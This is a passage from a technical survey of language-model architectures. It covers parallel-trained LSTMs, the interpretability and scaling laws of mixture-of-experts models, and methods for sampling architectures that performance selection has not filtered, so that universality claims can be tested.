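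Some of the advantage may come from the set-up. Beck and colleagues come from Hochreiter's group in Linz and the company NXAI, which develop xLSTM, and they based the recipe for both architectures on the one for xLSTM's largest model. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, which may not match running time on a particular chip. Context length also matters a great deal because the computation attention needs grows with the square of the length. As sequences get longer, the best transformer for a fixed amount of computation shrinks, while the best xLSTM stays about the same size. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens. The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts models and hybrids.

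The mLSTM gains its speed by giving up the nonlinear update of the classic LSTM. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, a project at Apple, kept the nonlinearity and looked for a faster way to train. A recurrent network computes $h_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l)$ for each position $l$ in turn. ParaRNN instead starts from a guess for all the states at once and measures the error $r_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l) - h_l$ at each position. The corrections $\delta_l$ to the guesses then follow

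$$\delta_l = J_l\,\delta_{l-1} + r_l ,$$

where $J_l$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the previous state. This equation is linear, so hardware can merge its steps in parallel as it does for Mamba. The procedure, Newton's method, repeats until the errors are negligible, and three rounds were enough for the networks Danieli and colleagues tried. They report speedups of up to 665 times over processing the sequence in order.

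This doesn't refute the argument by Merrill and colleagues that nonlinear recurrent networks are hard to parallelise. Their result concerns the hardest computations such networks can express, and Newton's method is only guaranteed to finish within as many rounds as there are tokens, which would be no faster than processing the tokens one at a time. Danieli and colleagues also simplified the cells so that each entry of the state depends on its own past but not on that of other entries, except for a link between the LSTM's two state vectors. The feed-forward layers mix the entries.

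With these changes, Danieli and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with about seven billion weights each. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, compared with 8.62 for Mamba-2 and 9.55 for a transformer. In small single-layer tests, both nonlinear networks learned parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones), while Mamba-2 and the transformer stayed near chance. The researchers present these results as proof that classic recurrent networks can compete once they train in parallel, but do not claim to have found the best design.

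So training speed is at least part of the reason the large language models of earlier years weren't LSTMs. But the LSTM that scaled has a different architecture from the one that failed the remainder test. Danieli and colleagues started from a transformer, replaced its attention layers with recurrent cells, and added the short convolution and gated residual layers from Mamba. If residual connections are what make remainders separable, they should be separable in this network, despite its nonlinear recurrence, and in xLSTM. Fu and colleagues found the spikes in xLSTM, but it isn't among the eight released models on which they ran the probe.

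## Mixture-of-experts models: a new architecture or the same one?

While ParaRNN and xLSTM replace a transformer's attention layers, mixture-of-experts (MoE) models keep them and change the feed-forward layers.

### What changes and what stays

| Part | Dense transformer | MoE transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Moves information between tokens | The same |
| Residual stream | Every layer adds its output to it | The same |
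| Normalisation | Usually RMSNorm before each step | The same |
| Optimiser and data | AdamW or Muon; next-token prediction on web text, code and books | The same, often with an extra loss that evens out the traffic between experts |
| Feed-forward layer | One per block, which processes every token | Many per block, a few of which process each token |
| Router | None | A small layer that scores the experts for each token |

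Even the feed-forward layer stays close to the original. Let $n_{ij}(h)$ be the activity of neuron $j$ in expert $i$, $d_{ij}$ the direction that this neuron adds to the residual stream, and $p_i(h)$ the router's weight for expert $i$, which is zero if the token doesn't go there. The layer's output is

$$f(h) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i(h)\, n_{ij}(h)\, d_{ij} .$$

A dense layer has the same formula with every $p_i$ equal to 1. An MoE layer is therefore a very wide feed-forward layer in which whole blocks of neurons switch off depending on the token.

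A research model from November 2026 in Raschka's catalogue gives an idea of the proportions. It reuses the 48-layer backbone of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and has 30.4 billion weights, of which 3.26 billion are active on any one token. Each token goes to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, or one sixteenth. If $X$ is the number of weights in experts and $R$ the number everywhere else, in billions, then

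$$X + R = 30.4, \qquad \tfrac{1}{16}X + R = 3.26,$$

so $X \approx 28.9$ and $R \approx 1.45$. About 95% of the weights belong to experts, but a token uses only 1.8 billion of those. It also passes through all 1.45 billion weights in the attention layers, embeddings and other shared parts, as it would in a dense transformer.

Experts can also be used in other kinds of network. Shazeer and others introduced them to language modelling in 2017, in a layer between LSTM blocks, according to *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine them with Mamba-2 layers. Mixture of experts is therefore better described as an option for many architectures than as a rival to the transformer.

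### Counting releases and counting designs

Of the 93 entries for 2026 in Raschka's catalogue, 71 (76%) use experts, including 20 of the 28 hybrids. The largest dense model has 33 billion weights. A population weighted by recent releases therefore consists mostly of MoE models. The catalogue doesn't record how much people use each model, so the share by use could be higher or lower, depending on how much work people give to the largest models and how much to the small dense ones that run on phones and laptops.

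If networks are classified by how tokens exchange information, however, the 71 MoE models add no class beyond those of the dense models. Google's Gemma 4 family has a dense model with 31 billion weights and an MoE model with 25 billion, and both use the same pattern of local and global attention. Qwen3.6 has a similar pair, and both models combine attention with linear recurrence. Many of the 71 are also close relatives, such as the three GLM releases that share one backbone of 744 billion weights.

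Whether mixture-of-experts (MoE) models should count as a separate architecture depends on the trait. If a trait comes from the residual stream, dense and MoE models will almost certainly share it, and adding 71 MoE models to a sample hardly raises its effective size. The nearly perfect number features of DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, may be an example. But if a claim concerns feed-forward neurons, a sample of dense models leaves out the design that most new releases use.

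### Superposition in small models

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once. Routing might reduce the need for superposition, because features that belong to different experts can't interfere with each other inside the experts.

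Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on toy networks that compress a list of 100 artificial features and then reconstruct it. They gave a dense network 20 hidden dimensions and divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with roughly the same fraction of experts active each time. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. Dense networks also reconstructed the features slightly better, though the difference shrank with more experts.

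This difference comes from routing, since nothing else significant changed. But the toy networks have no residual stream. In a language model, all the experts add their outputs to the same vector, so their features can still overlap there even if they are separate inside the experts.

### Probing experts in released models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in six dense and six MoE language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as "adjective", "superscript in LaTeX" and "function call in code", and trained probes to recognise them using 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to recognise a concept, that neuron is probably dedicated to it. The MoE models often reached nearly their best score with a single neuron, while the dense models usually needed more. MoE models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts did better. Mixtral,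 which uses 2 of 8, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

The MoE models had two advantages in this test: more candidates for the best score and more neurons. For each concept, the team kept the score of the best layer in a dense model but of the best expert in an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts with 4.7 million neurons in total, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with about 350,000 neurons. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts, so having more candidates could also produce part of the trend with sparsity.

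The MoE probes also saw only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert in question. The team scored probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the probe flags. If a fraction $\pi$ of the tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that flags everything scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

A classifier that labels every token as an example of a concept has an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced sample and 0.95 if nine tokens in ten are examples. An expert that receives mostly LaTeX would therefore make a LaTeX concept look easy to detect, unless the researchers rebalanced the sample after routing. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. In an MoE model, then, the router and the neuron may identify the concept together. This differs from a dense model, but it doesn't mean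 that the neuron itself is more selective.

Herbst and colleagues' best control compares OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights with 1 billion active, to the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE's neurons were clearly easier to read, although the two models have about the same total size. The researchers attribute this to sparse routing. However, the models are separate releases, so they may also differ in training data and recipe.

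Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. They gave a language model the passages on which each expert contributed most to the residual stream, asked for a one-sentence label, and had another model use the label to recognise new passages. Most experts in the 14 layers they studied scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets. They then wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, and in most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to the expected word. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left a given expert out 80% of the time. An expert selected at the average rate would be left out 87.5% of the time, so the useful evidence is how consistently the router selected each expert on its matching prompts.

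### One matched pair

None of these comparisons used models that differ only in routing. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati came closer in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026). They trained a dense and an MoE transformer, each with five layers and the same number of active weights, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Then they fitted a crosscoder to the third layer of both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activity of two models from one set of features. It gives each feature one direction per model, and the relative length of the two directions shows which model uses the feature. They classed a feature as shared if the shorter direction was at least 60% as long as the longer one.

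By this rule, 18,940 features (82% of the total) were shared, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 910 were specific to the MoE model. A large overlap would be expected because the models share data, attention and residual streams. Routing may account for some of the unshared features, but it's hard to say how many, because two dense models with different random seeds would also have unmatched features, and the team didn't train such a pair.

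The number of shared features is also uncertain. Many features had similar lengths in the two models but pointed in unrelated directions. This can easily happen with a feature that both models share, because separately trained networks have no common set of axes, but the team took it as a sign that the ordinary crosscoder overstates how much the models share. The final version of the method forces a chosen group of features to have identical directions in both models, which may have made some shared features harder to find.

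Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the MoE model develops more specialised features. Their measurements fit this conclusion poorly, because the features specific to the MoE model were active on more tokens than the shared features, while those specific to the dense model were active on fewer. They recommend checking by hand what the features mean.

Larger matched pairs would be more informative, but the released dense and MoE models from the same family differ in depth. The dense Gemma 4 model has 60 layers and the MoE one has 30, while the Qwen3.6 models have 64 and 40, so any internal difference between the models in a pair could come from depth. None of the studies above compared the circuits of a dense and an MoE model trained on the same data, or measured how similar two MoE models with different seeds are.

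Designers can also build an MoE model to be interpretable. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, enforced sparse activity inside each expert and changed the router to favour the sparsest experts. They report that the resulting model was more interpretable than sparse autoencoders and predicted text better than GPT-2. This is evidence of what routing makes possible, but ordinary MoE models don't have these modifications.

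### Topic, token or syntax

Researchers have disagreed about what determines which expert a token goes to. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the router depends mostly on the token's identity and hardly on its context or topic. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), Mixtral's developers found little specialisation by subject, while OLMoE's developers found clearer patterns by subject and vocabulary.

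Looking at layers separately resolves part of the disagreement. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) tested the claim from *OpenMoE* on code and found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. We would expect this because the router reads from the residual stream, which gains context only as attention layers add it. Dense transformers also build up context this way, so in this respect routing is a new place to observe a behavior they share.

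Patterns in later layers have more to do with function. *Self-Routing* (2026), which uses a modified router, assigned about 4.5 million tokens of web text to their top experts. Early layers were noisy, but from the middle layers on, different experts received punctuation, function words or numbers.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. They grouped OLMoE's output vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as specialisation in fine-grained operations. But this kind of measure tends to rise when the same words are divided more finely, even if the expert's real specialty is a broad subject. Expert labels such as "closing LaTeX brackets" are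 better evidence for their view, although they also found an expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

### Scaling laws

For dense transformers, the Chinchilla law describes how the loss $L$ depends on the number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = c + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} .$$

The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Krajewski and colleagues trained more than 100 models to test whether MoE models follow the same law. Each expert layer in their models had 64 times as many weights as an ordinary feed-forward layer, and they varied the size of the experts. Their formula replaces $a$ with $a + g/G^{\gamma}$, where $G$ is the size of the ordinary layer divided by the size of an expert. Smaller experts therefore reduce the loss, but with diminishing returns.

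The fitted exponents for MoE models were close to those for dense models but not equal. The size exponent $\alpha$ was 0.115 for MoE models and 0.126 for dense ones, and the data exponent $\beta$ was 0.147 for MoE models and 0.127 for dense ones. Doubling the training text therefore shrinks the data term by about 10% in an MoE model and 8% in a dense one. The common form is weaker evidence of universality than it seems, because the team took it from work on dense models and then confirmed that it fits. They also assumed that $c$ is the same for both designs, because they took it to reflect only the data.

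Another formula drops that assumption. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refits a law from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), by Abnar and others. The law contains the term $c/(1-S)^{\lambda}$, where $S$ measures how sparse the model is. This term doesn't depend on size or data, so the loss that remains as both grow without bound depends on the architecture. Both formulas fit their own experiments well, so it is still unclear whether dense and MoE models approach the same limit.

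The effects of a training set-up can also be mistaken for properties of the architecture. Clark and others concluded in 2022 that MoE models lose their advantage over dense models as they grow, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the training data with model size, the advantage widened.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a single scaling law to over 280 experiments on dense and MoE models. It treats a dense model as an MoE model with one expert and lets the exponents vary with the number of experts. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares dense models with eight-expert MoE models and concludes that the same power-law framework applies to both.

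To compare the three studies, one can ask how the best model size grows with the training budget. Computation is roughly proportional to $C = ND$, where $N$ now counts active weights. Substituting $D = C/N$ into the law and minimising the loss gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The values of $p$ below come from the published exponents or, for Ludziejewski and colleagues, from their table of optimal sizes.

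| Study | MoE design | $p$, dense | $p$, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Expert layers 64 times larger | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 8 experts | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 8 experts | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 32 experts | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The dense values are nearly the same, and the MoE values are higher in every row. With ten times the budget, the best dense model has about 3.2 times as many weights, and the best eight-expert model has about 3.9 times as many active ones. This consistently suggests that routing changes an exponent, although the studies by Krajewski and by Ludziejewski share several authors. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most MoE scaling studies hold attention and the other parts fixed, which helps isolate the effect of routing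 but leaves it untested on other backbones.

A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), instead recovers the dense exponents for MoE models when size is measured in active weights, and predicts that extra experts mainly change the constants. In the physicists' terms, dense and MoE transformers would then belong to the same universality class, while a real change in exponent would put them in different classes. Over a short range of sizes, a small change in an exponent is hard to distinguish from a change in a constant. The joint fit uses models with at most 2.7 billion active weights, and the largest optimal sizes in its table, up to 18.8 billion, are extrapolations.

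## How to sample architectures that selection has not filtered

Nearly all the networks compared so far had passed the selection filter before anyone looked inside them. To find out how common a trait is among candidate architectures, researchers need to sample them without regard to performance.

### Random draws from a stated space

One option is to define a set of architectures in advance and sample from it at random. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, call such a set a design space and define it by a network template and a list of allowed values for each setting. Their simplest templates, for classifying small photographs, have three stages, each with 9 options for the number of blocks and 12 for the number of channels. Each template allows $(9 \times 12)^3$, or about 1.26 million, designs.

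They drew designs uniformly at random, trained each one, and plotted an error-distribution curve. If $n$ networks have errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the height of the curve at error $e$ is

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e],$$

the share of networks with an error below $e$. Suppose five networks from space A have errors of 5.5, 6.2, 6.8, 7.4 and 9.1%, and five from space B have errors of 5.3, 7.6, 8.8, 9.5 and 12.0%. The curves then pass through these values:

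| Error below | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 7% | 60% | 20% |
| 8% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% |

A typical network from space A is better than a typical network from space B, although space B contains the best single network. The best result also depends on how many designs someone tries. Radosavovic and colleagues compared samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same space. The larger sample contained the better top network in 90% of repeated trials, although the two samples had nearly identical error distributions. Transformers have had a similar advantage over newer designs, because far more people have tried variations on them.

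Two of the spaces differ only in whether each block has a residual connection. More than 80% of the residual networks had an error below 8%, compared with about 15% of the plain ones. A filter that kept only networks below 8% would therefore keep residual networks about 5 times as often as plain ones. If 30% of the candidates were residual, about 70% of the networks left after filtering would be. The factor of 5 is measured for one step of selection, and only for small image classifiers trained with one recipe.

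Random draws also avoid the problem of related models, as long as the claim is about the space they come from. If 100 randomly drawn networks all have a trait, the rate of exceptions in that space is probably below 3%. For ten released models, the limit was 26% even if they were fully independent. Sampling small networks takes fairly little compute. Radosavovic and colleagues found that 100 to 1,000 networks give a stable curve, and training 500 of theirs took about 250 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 192 hours for a single standard network on the larger ImageNet dataset.

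### Training every member of a space

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) avoided sampling error by training every network in their search space. Each network repeats a small module, called a cell, with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Each node between the input and output performs a small convolution, a larger one, or a pooling step. Removing duplicates left about 423,000 designs. The team trained each design three times at each of four training lengths, which produced over five million trained networks and took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

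A claim about "all" architectures in this benchmark has an exact meaning, but the population is narrow. Every convolution comes with batch normalisation, so the results can't show whether a trait depends on it. Ying and colleagues also set the limits so that the space would include cells like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful families of image network. Selection had therefore influenced the space before any of its networks were trained.

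*NAS-Bench-NLP* (2020) applies the method to language, covering more than 14,000 recurrent designs, each trained to predict text. This is a tiny sample of the space, which has at least $10^{53}$ members according to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022). Later studies can also drop failed networks. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) started from 14,322 of these designs and discarded those that hadn't finished training or that its metrics couldn't score, leaving 8,795, a loss of 39%. That is reasonable for testing a search method, but a study of universality should report the failures, because they affect what share of the space has the trait.

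Researchers can also reintroduce selection when they refine the space they sample from. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) uses error distributions to narrow a space towards settings that work well, so a random sample from the narrowed space contains only designs that resemble the successful ones.

### Looking inside the sampled networks

Ying and colleagues recorded accuracy, training time and size, but not what the networks had learned. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, went further and compared internal activity in 2,000 of the NAS-Bench-101 designs. They recorded each network's responses to the same images at five layers. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centred tables of responses from two networks, the distance between them is

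$$\theta(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \arccos \frac{\langle X,\, YQ\rangle}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|},$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. The distance is zero if one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far apart. With this property the team could place all 2,000 networks as points on a kind of map with about 20 dimensions, while changing most distances by less than 10%.

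Networks that were close together at a middle layer tended to be close at the other layers too. A network's position on the map also predicted its accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer. That layer has the same design in every network, so differences there must come from the training signals that the later layers send back.

This result means that selecting networks for accuracy also selects for certain representations, because the accurate networks come from particular regions of the map. It does not show how much more alike those networks are than the rest. Williams and colleagues also warn that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses.

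Researchers could extend the method by testing every sampled network for one specific trait. Suppose 300 of 1,000 random networks have the trait, and 80 of the 100 most accurate ones do. The trait's share is then $p = 0.3$ before filtering for accuracy and $q = 0.8$ after, an increase of 0.5. The filter keeps $80/300$ of the networks with the trait and $20/700$ of those without it, a ratio of about 9.

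### Minimal pairs

Researchers cannot learn what a part does by sampling from a space in which every network has it. They need a minimal pair, two networks that differ in one part and share their data, size and optimiser, such as an LSTM with and without residual connections. A pair takes only two training runs, plus repeats, so researchers can use larger networks than they could in a random sample.

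*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 models at three sizes, nearly all trained on a trillion tokens. It tests Canon, a light layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, in a Llama-type transformer and in three linear designs, one of them Mamba-2. Models of the same size share their training tokens, data order, tokenizer, depth and width. The paper compares task scores, but anyone with the weights could test these matched models for internal traits.

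Using several base designs matters because the effect of a part can depend on the rest of the network. For a trait score $T$, the effect in base design $a$ is

$$\Delta_a = T_{a,\ \text{with part}} - T_{a,\ \text{without part}} .$$

In the experiments on number embeddings, for instance, replacing AdamW with Muon raised the last-digit score in the transformer but lowered it in Mamba-2.

A difference between architectures is informative only if it is larger than the variation between runs of the same design, so each architecture in a pair also needs repeated runs. Radosavovic and colleagues found that fixing the random seed hardly reduced this variation, because the chips' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained a transformer, Mamba and RWKV with six seeds each, on the same text in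 the same order, with about two billion tokens per model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) retrained small transformer variants up to 50 times each to measure how much attention heads vary between runs.

### Comparison at equal loss

A minimal pair can still mislead if the part that differs changes how much the network learns. Fu and colleagues found that the last-digit probe's score rose smoothly as their transformer trained, so a network that has learned less from the same text may score lower whatever its architecture.

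In a matched-loss comparison, researchers compare the networks at the point where each reaches the same loss. Let $T_a(L)$ be the trait score of architecture $a$ when its loss is $L$. If the survivor $a$ finishes at loss $L_a$ and the discarded design $b$ at $L_b$, the difference between the finished networks splits into two parts:

$$T_a(L_a) - T_b(L_b) = \underbrace{T_a(L_a) - T_a(L_b)}_{\text{competence}} + \underbrace{T_a(L_b) - T_b(L_b)}_{\text{architecture}} .$$

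Suppose a transformer scores 85 at the end of training and a discarded recurrent network scores 0 with a higher loss. The researchers then score the transformer's checkpoint at that higher loss. If the checkpoint scores 60, architecture accounts for 60 of the 85 points. If it scores 5, nearly all of the difference comes from competence, and the recurrent network is not a real exception.

Comparing a surviving design with a discarded one at equal loss takes little extra compute if the developers saved checkpoints during training. Otherwise someone has to retrain the surviving design or train the discarded one for longer. Loss per token is comparable only between networks with the same tokenizer. Overall loss is also an average over all tokens, and numbers are a small share of most text, so two networks can have the same overall loss while one predicts numbers much better. For a trait about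 numbers, it would be better to match the loss on numbers. A small network at the end of training and a large one stopped early may also differ at equal loss, which is a reason to test several sizes of each design.

### When the loser had worse training

Poor tuning can make a good design look incompetent. Radosavovic and colleagues trained three image networks with their default recipe and again with a longer recipe that had more regularisation:

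| Network | Error, default recipe | Error, enhanced recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.91% | 3.65% |
| ResNeXt variant | 4.90% | 2.75% |
| Best network from the DARTS search | 5.21% | 2.63% |

The training recipe changed the errors by more than the choice of network did, and it reversed the ranking of the ResNeXt and DARTS networks. Radosavovic and colleagues also cite language-modelling studies in which the original LSTM outperformed more recent designs after its settings were thoroughly explored. Transformer baselines can be undertuned too. In *Physics of Language Models*, a plain Llama model with eight billion weights scored 2.5 points above NVIDIA's transformer baseline, which had the same training data and budget.

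Undertuning can cause errors in either direction when researchers test universality claims. A poorly trained architecture that selection rejected may lack the trait because it learned little, and researchers then record a false exception. Or they may discard the architecture as incompetent and miss a possible counterexample. A universality claim can fairly exclude designs that never learn, but only after someone has seriously tried to train them.

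The best protection against tuning bias is to give every design the same tuning effort. Ying and colleagues chose one set of training settings by average accuracy on 50 random designs. This is fair to typical designs but may harm unusual ones. The Canon experiments included a learning-rate search for each design. Their summary gives the best score on each task, and an appendix lists every run, so readers can check whether a result depends on one lucky setting.

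### Machine-generated designs as a sample of rejects

Automated discovery systems propose many designs that perform badly, and some keep a record of them. Cheng and colleagues used the Genesys search to generate 1,162 new language-model designs and pretrained 1,062 of them. The designs and code are public, so other researchers could retrain the low-scoring designs and check them for a given trait. If the trait is as common among low scorers as among high scorers, selection on performance probably hasn't produced it.

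The rejected Genesys designs come from only one stage of the filter. Before a design trains, one language-model agent reviews the proposal and compares it with earlier ones. Another agent rates the code, which must score at least three out of five, and the design must also pass automatic checks. Nearly all the designs descend from five published ones.

The EvoTreeNAD search by Yu and colleagues avoids that last restriction because it starts from an empty root instead of existing designs. It also records scores for networks that it stops early. However, it records only designs with a valid score, and after a failure it tries to write the code again. The search also develops high-scoring families further, so a random draw from its record would contain too many of their members. Both systems use language models trained on published research, so their proposals probably resemble existing architectures.

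### Whether small-scale traits persist

Sampling unfiltered designs is practical only at small scale, while many universality claims concern large models. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, training one network with eight billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 2,700 times as much computation as training one of the 300-million-weight networks that Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens. A laboratory with just enough computation to train a random sample of 1,000 small networks could not train a single large one.

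Some traits persist across model sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* reports consistent phases of behaviour during training in Pythia transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights. These phases are a trait of behaviour, though, so networks with different internals could share them. The last digit was readable in released models with 124 million to 671 billion weights.

Other traits depend on network size, like the remainder after division by 3 and the GRU's way of storing sequences. So a trait's absence from a small network is weak evidence that a large one lacks it, and its presence is only somewhat better evidence that a large one has it.

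The evidence on circuits is less encouraging for universality. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits for tasks with several steps differ between architectures of about a billion weights. It does not settle whether they also differ at 70 billion weights and above. If they do, researchers would have to search for the circuits again in each large model, though models of the same class, such as mixture-of-experts models of a given size, may share some regularities. In the billion-weight models, circuits for induction and for attending to the previous token formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of training tokens. Short training runs may therefore be enough to test unfiltered designs for these simple circuits, which would save compute.

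Researchers could also carry a sample up to larger sizes without reintroducing the filter. Genesys moves promising designs to the next size, so its larger models are a filtered sample. A study of universality could move up some weak designs as well, chosen at random with known probabilities. If design $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of moving up, and $t_i$ is 1 when the larger version has the trait and 0 otherwise, the estimated share among all $N$ small designs is

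$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{moved up}} \frac{t_i}{\pi_i} .$$

For example, suppose a study scales up the best 50 of 1,000 small designs, along with 20 chosen at random from the other 950. If 45 of the best and 6 of the random ones have the trait, the estimated share among all 1,000 designs is $(45 + 950 \times 0.3)/1000 = 0.33$, compared with 90% among the best 50. With only 20 random designs, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, but it would still show a large effect of selection. The study would need to train only 70 larger models.

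### Rewriting a universality claim

Consider the claim "language models learn the same features whatever their architecture". It names neither a trait that an experiment can test nor a population. The experiments on number embeddings supply enough detail to restate the claim for one feature, the last digit of a number:

| Part of the claim | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Trait | A linear probe can read the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999 from their embeddings |
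| Population | Networks of about 300 million weights that learn to predict the next token of educational web text |
| Sample | A transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, each trained with two optimisers, and an LSTM trained with one |
| Shared parts | Tokenizer and training text in all four; residual stream and normalisation in all but the LSTM |
| Null baseline | 0 for the frequency of each number in the text; 27 to 29 for word-association methods without layers |
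| Known exceptions | The plain LSTM, near 0; the LSTM with residual connections, 39 |

The restated claim would read: "In three language-model designs with a residual stream and normalisation, trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer, a linear probe recovers the last digit of a number with a score of 70 to 85, where 0 is chance. Word-association methods score below 30 on the same text. A plain LSTM scores near 0, and adding residual connections raises its score to 39."

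To drop this version's condition about the residual stream, someone would need a design without a residual stream that reaches the same loss on numbers and still has the trait. Released models with up to 671 billion weights could support dropping the condition about size, though all of them had survived selection. The three seeds behind each score seem to apply to the probe, so measuring how much the scores vary between networks would also require repeated training runs.

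The broader claim about features rests mainly on the comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Limited to that evidence, it would read, "Sparse autoencoder features in a small transformer have an average correlation of 0.74 with their best match in a small Mamba model, compared with 0.76 for a second transformer. The transformer and Mamba models both have a residual stream and were trained on the same text, and complex features match less well than single-token features." This version still lacks a null baseline.
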